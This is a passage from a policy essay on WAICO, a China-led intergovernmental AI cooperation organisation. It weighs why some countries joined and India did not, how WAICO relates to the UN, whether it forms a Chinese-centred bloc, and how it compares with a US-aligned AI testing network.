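Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large economies with other possible partners, and their reasons for joining have to be inferred from their other policies. Brazil had hosted the BRICS summit at which leaders called for open-source development and shared technology, both of which WAICO promises. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, to sign the agreement, which suggests it was mainly interested in investment and industry. South Africa, like most of its neighbours, is short of computing power.

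Relations with Washington may also have played a part. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 50 percent on many Brazilian goods and 30 percent on many South African ones. This gave both governments good reason to want more partners, although it doesn't explain why they would join a particular AI organisation.

Chinese models are also much cheaper. Kapoor and Saad, two researchers at India's Institute for Competitiveness, compared prices in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of output, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, about 34 times as much. Governments can also download many Chinese models, run them on their own computers and adapt them to local needs.

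A country can use DeepSeek without joining WAICO, so price is a better explanation for governments' interest in Chinese AI than for their decision to sign a treaty. Members presumably hope for something more, such as a say in the standards or better access to training and joint projects.

### Why India stayed out

India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not join the organisation. *India's World*, an Indian foreign affairs magazine, attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. Those relations have been difficult since June 2020, when fighting on the India-China border killed at least 20 Indian soldiers. India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps.

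Still, India was a founding member of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it is the second-largest shareholder and the biggest borrower. The bank lends India money for roads and railways, whereas WAICO would work on standards for a technology that India hopes to sell. India may also have been reluctant to follow China's lead only five months after hosting its own AI summit.

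*India's World* correctly calls India the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO, but this makes India sound more isolated than it is. Three later members (Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) were not on the August list either.

Even outside WAICO, India depends on foreign AI. Some Indian start-ups develop products on American models and then switch to cheaper Chinese ones. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that access to either country's technology "can be shut down overnight". His warning applies best to models that run on the foreign supplier's servers. China couldn't take back a model that an Indian company had already downloaded, though it could stop Chinese companies from releasing new ones.

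American supply has been no more dependable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. India has been slow to build an alternative, spending only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it set aside for AI in the year to March 2026. Kapoor and Saad recommend that India use a mix of foreign technologies for now while investing in its own, which is sensible but requires the government to spend the money it sets aside.

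India may not be able to ignore WAICO for long. According to *India's World*, China plans to expand the organisation's work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both. India could end up discussing WAICO's proposals in those groups without having had a vote on them in Shanghai.

### Does it fit with the UN as main channel?

Chinese officials argue that WAICO supports the UN. Under the agreement, the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

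The reference to the UN Charter does little to show that the organization is part of the UN. Governments often refer to the Charter in their treaties, including the treaty that founded NATO, which is not a UN body.

Guterres's remark is better evidence, since he could have stayed away or asked China to put its effort into the UN instead. But he was speaking about his host's project at China's conference, and the source for his words is China's state news agency. He also told the audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". WAICO has more than a handful of members, but this statement supports the UN more strongly than WAICO because the UN has 193 members.

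His phrase is also only partly right. WAICO continues the 2023 initiative's emphasis on sovereignty and help for developing countries. In that initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution for AI, but WAICO's founders set it up outside that framework. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

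WAICO is still consistent with China's use of "main channel", which leaves room for other bodies beside the UN, but this is partly because the phrase is too vague to rule out much. It is harder to say whether WAICO will strengthen the UN's work in practice or compete with it.

WAICO and the UN overlap most in capacity-building, the subject developing countries care about most at the UN. If China paid for a training centre in Addis Ababa through WAICO, Ethiopia would gain and the UN would have one fewer country to help. But Ethiopia might have less reason to press for the UN's proposed fund, in which China would be one donor among several and recipients might have more choice of suppliers. WAICO also adds to the number of AI forums that small ministries struggle to follow.

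*Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, gives the best argument for a separate organisation. It points out that technology is moving fast while governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly underrepresented. WAICO would give those countries a permanent way to take part. This is a reasonable reply to those who want them to wait for the UN, whose AI fund still has no public pledges. But a new organisation could make governance more fragmented.

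WAICO could reduce the conflict by tying itself to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own treaty and members but reports to the General Assembly every year. If WAICO did the same, countries that hadn't joined could question its work in a forum where they have a seat.

### Is it a bloc?

Critics of WAICO worry more about China's influence over the members than about the UN. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *India's World*, thinks China wants developing countries to accept its "state-centric governance vision of technology" while the United States retreats from global talks on AI. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation calls the strategy "selective shaping". He thinks China is concentrating on areas where it has an advantage, particularly technical standards, capacity-building and winning over developing countries.

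Neither account quite predicts a closed bloc, but Kapoor and Saad come closer. They think WAICO makes rival AI blocs around the United States and China more plausible and could grow into an AI ecosystem centred on China.

If WAICO makes its members more dependent on Chinese technology, it will most likely do so through standards. Members might agree on a WAICO standard for chatbots in public services, based on a Chinese draft because China has the most engineers to write one. A health ministry could then require the standard when it buys software. Chinese products would already comply, and local programmers would learn to build on them. After a few years it would be expensive to switch, even though nobody had ordered the ministry to choose a Chinese supplier.

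The content of such a standard matters more for safety than who sells the product. Some Chinese testers check models for output that their government considers harmful, which can include political criticism. A standard that combined these checks with checks for dangerous medical advice could spread censorship in the name of safety. Several WAICO members would welcome the censorship, and their citizens would have little say.

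Some evidence suggests that WAICO is not a closed bloc. Zhaslan Madiyev, who signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, had signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington weeks earlier, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba may be looking for an alternative to the United States, but Kazakhstan, Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia seem to want deals with all sides.

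Kapoor and Saad accept that many countries may prefer a mix of suppliers and that AI research is highly international, but reply that the two powers' own actions point towards blocs. Most of their examples are American, including export controls on chips, new licensing rules in May 2026 for Chinese entities abroad, and closer checks on NVIDIA's customers in Asia. These examples support the idea that the world is dividing, but they are little evidence of WAICO's part in it. A Malaysian company that can't get American chips would look to Chinese suppliers whether or not Malaysia had signed an agreement in Shanghai.

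### Does the same charge apply to the Network?

Much of the criticism of WAICO also applies to the Network, which is outside the UN too. The worry that a powerful country might use WAICO to spread its own standards applies to the Network as well. Most of the Network's members are allies or close partners of the United States, its first guidance builds mainly on an American document, and the American testing center says it takes part to promote American interests and values.

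The groups also have a similar balance of technical strength. According to the UN Scientific Panel's count of notable AI models for 2025, one member of each group produced far more models than all the group's other members combined.

| | WAICO | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 signatories, by China's count | 10 |
| Share of world population | About 40% | About 14% |
| Entry | Open to any state | Same ten members since 2024 |
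| Legal basis | Treaty, with a Council and Secretariat | No authority over members |
| Main work | Capacity-building, standards, industrial cooperation | Methods for testing AI models |
| Strongest member in AI | China | United States |

The Network is more exclusive than WAICO, which at least invites every country, including the United States. The Network has not admitted a new member in two years. *Guangming Daily* contrasts China's open organisation with other countries' "small circles" and "digital high walls", and "small circle" is a fair description of the Network.

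The Network, however, has shown that it can work without its strongest member in charge. Britain took over as coordinator, and the July 2025 testing exercise went ahead without the United States. WAICO seems unlikely to continue in Shanghai if China loses interest. The Network has also published guidance that outsiders can read and criticise, while WAICO is still being set up. The United States doesn't claim that the UN should be the main channel, so it is not inconsistent on that point, but its rejection of global governance is hardly better for countries that want a say.

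Kenya could find out how open WAICO is to outside standards by proposing that it use the Network's public guidance as a starting point for testing AI in members' own languages. China might object to the American influence on the text, but the method itself (choosing a suitable test, trying hard to draw out the model's abilities and keeping good records) is not particularly American. If WAICO adopted useful methods whatever their origin, it would be much harder to dismiss as a Chinese bloc.
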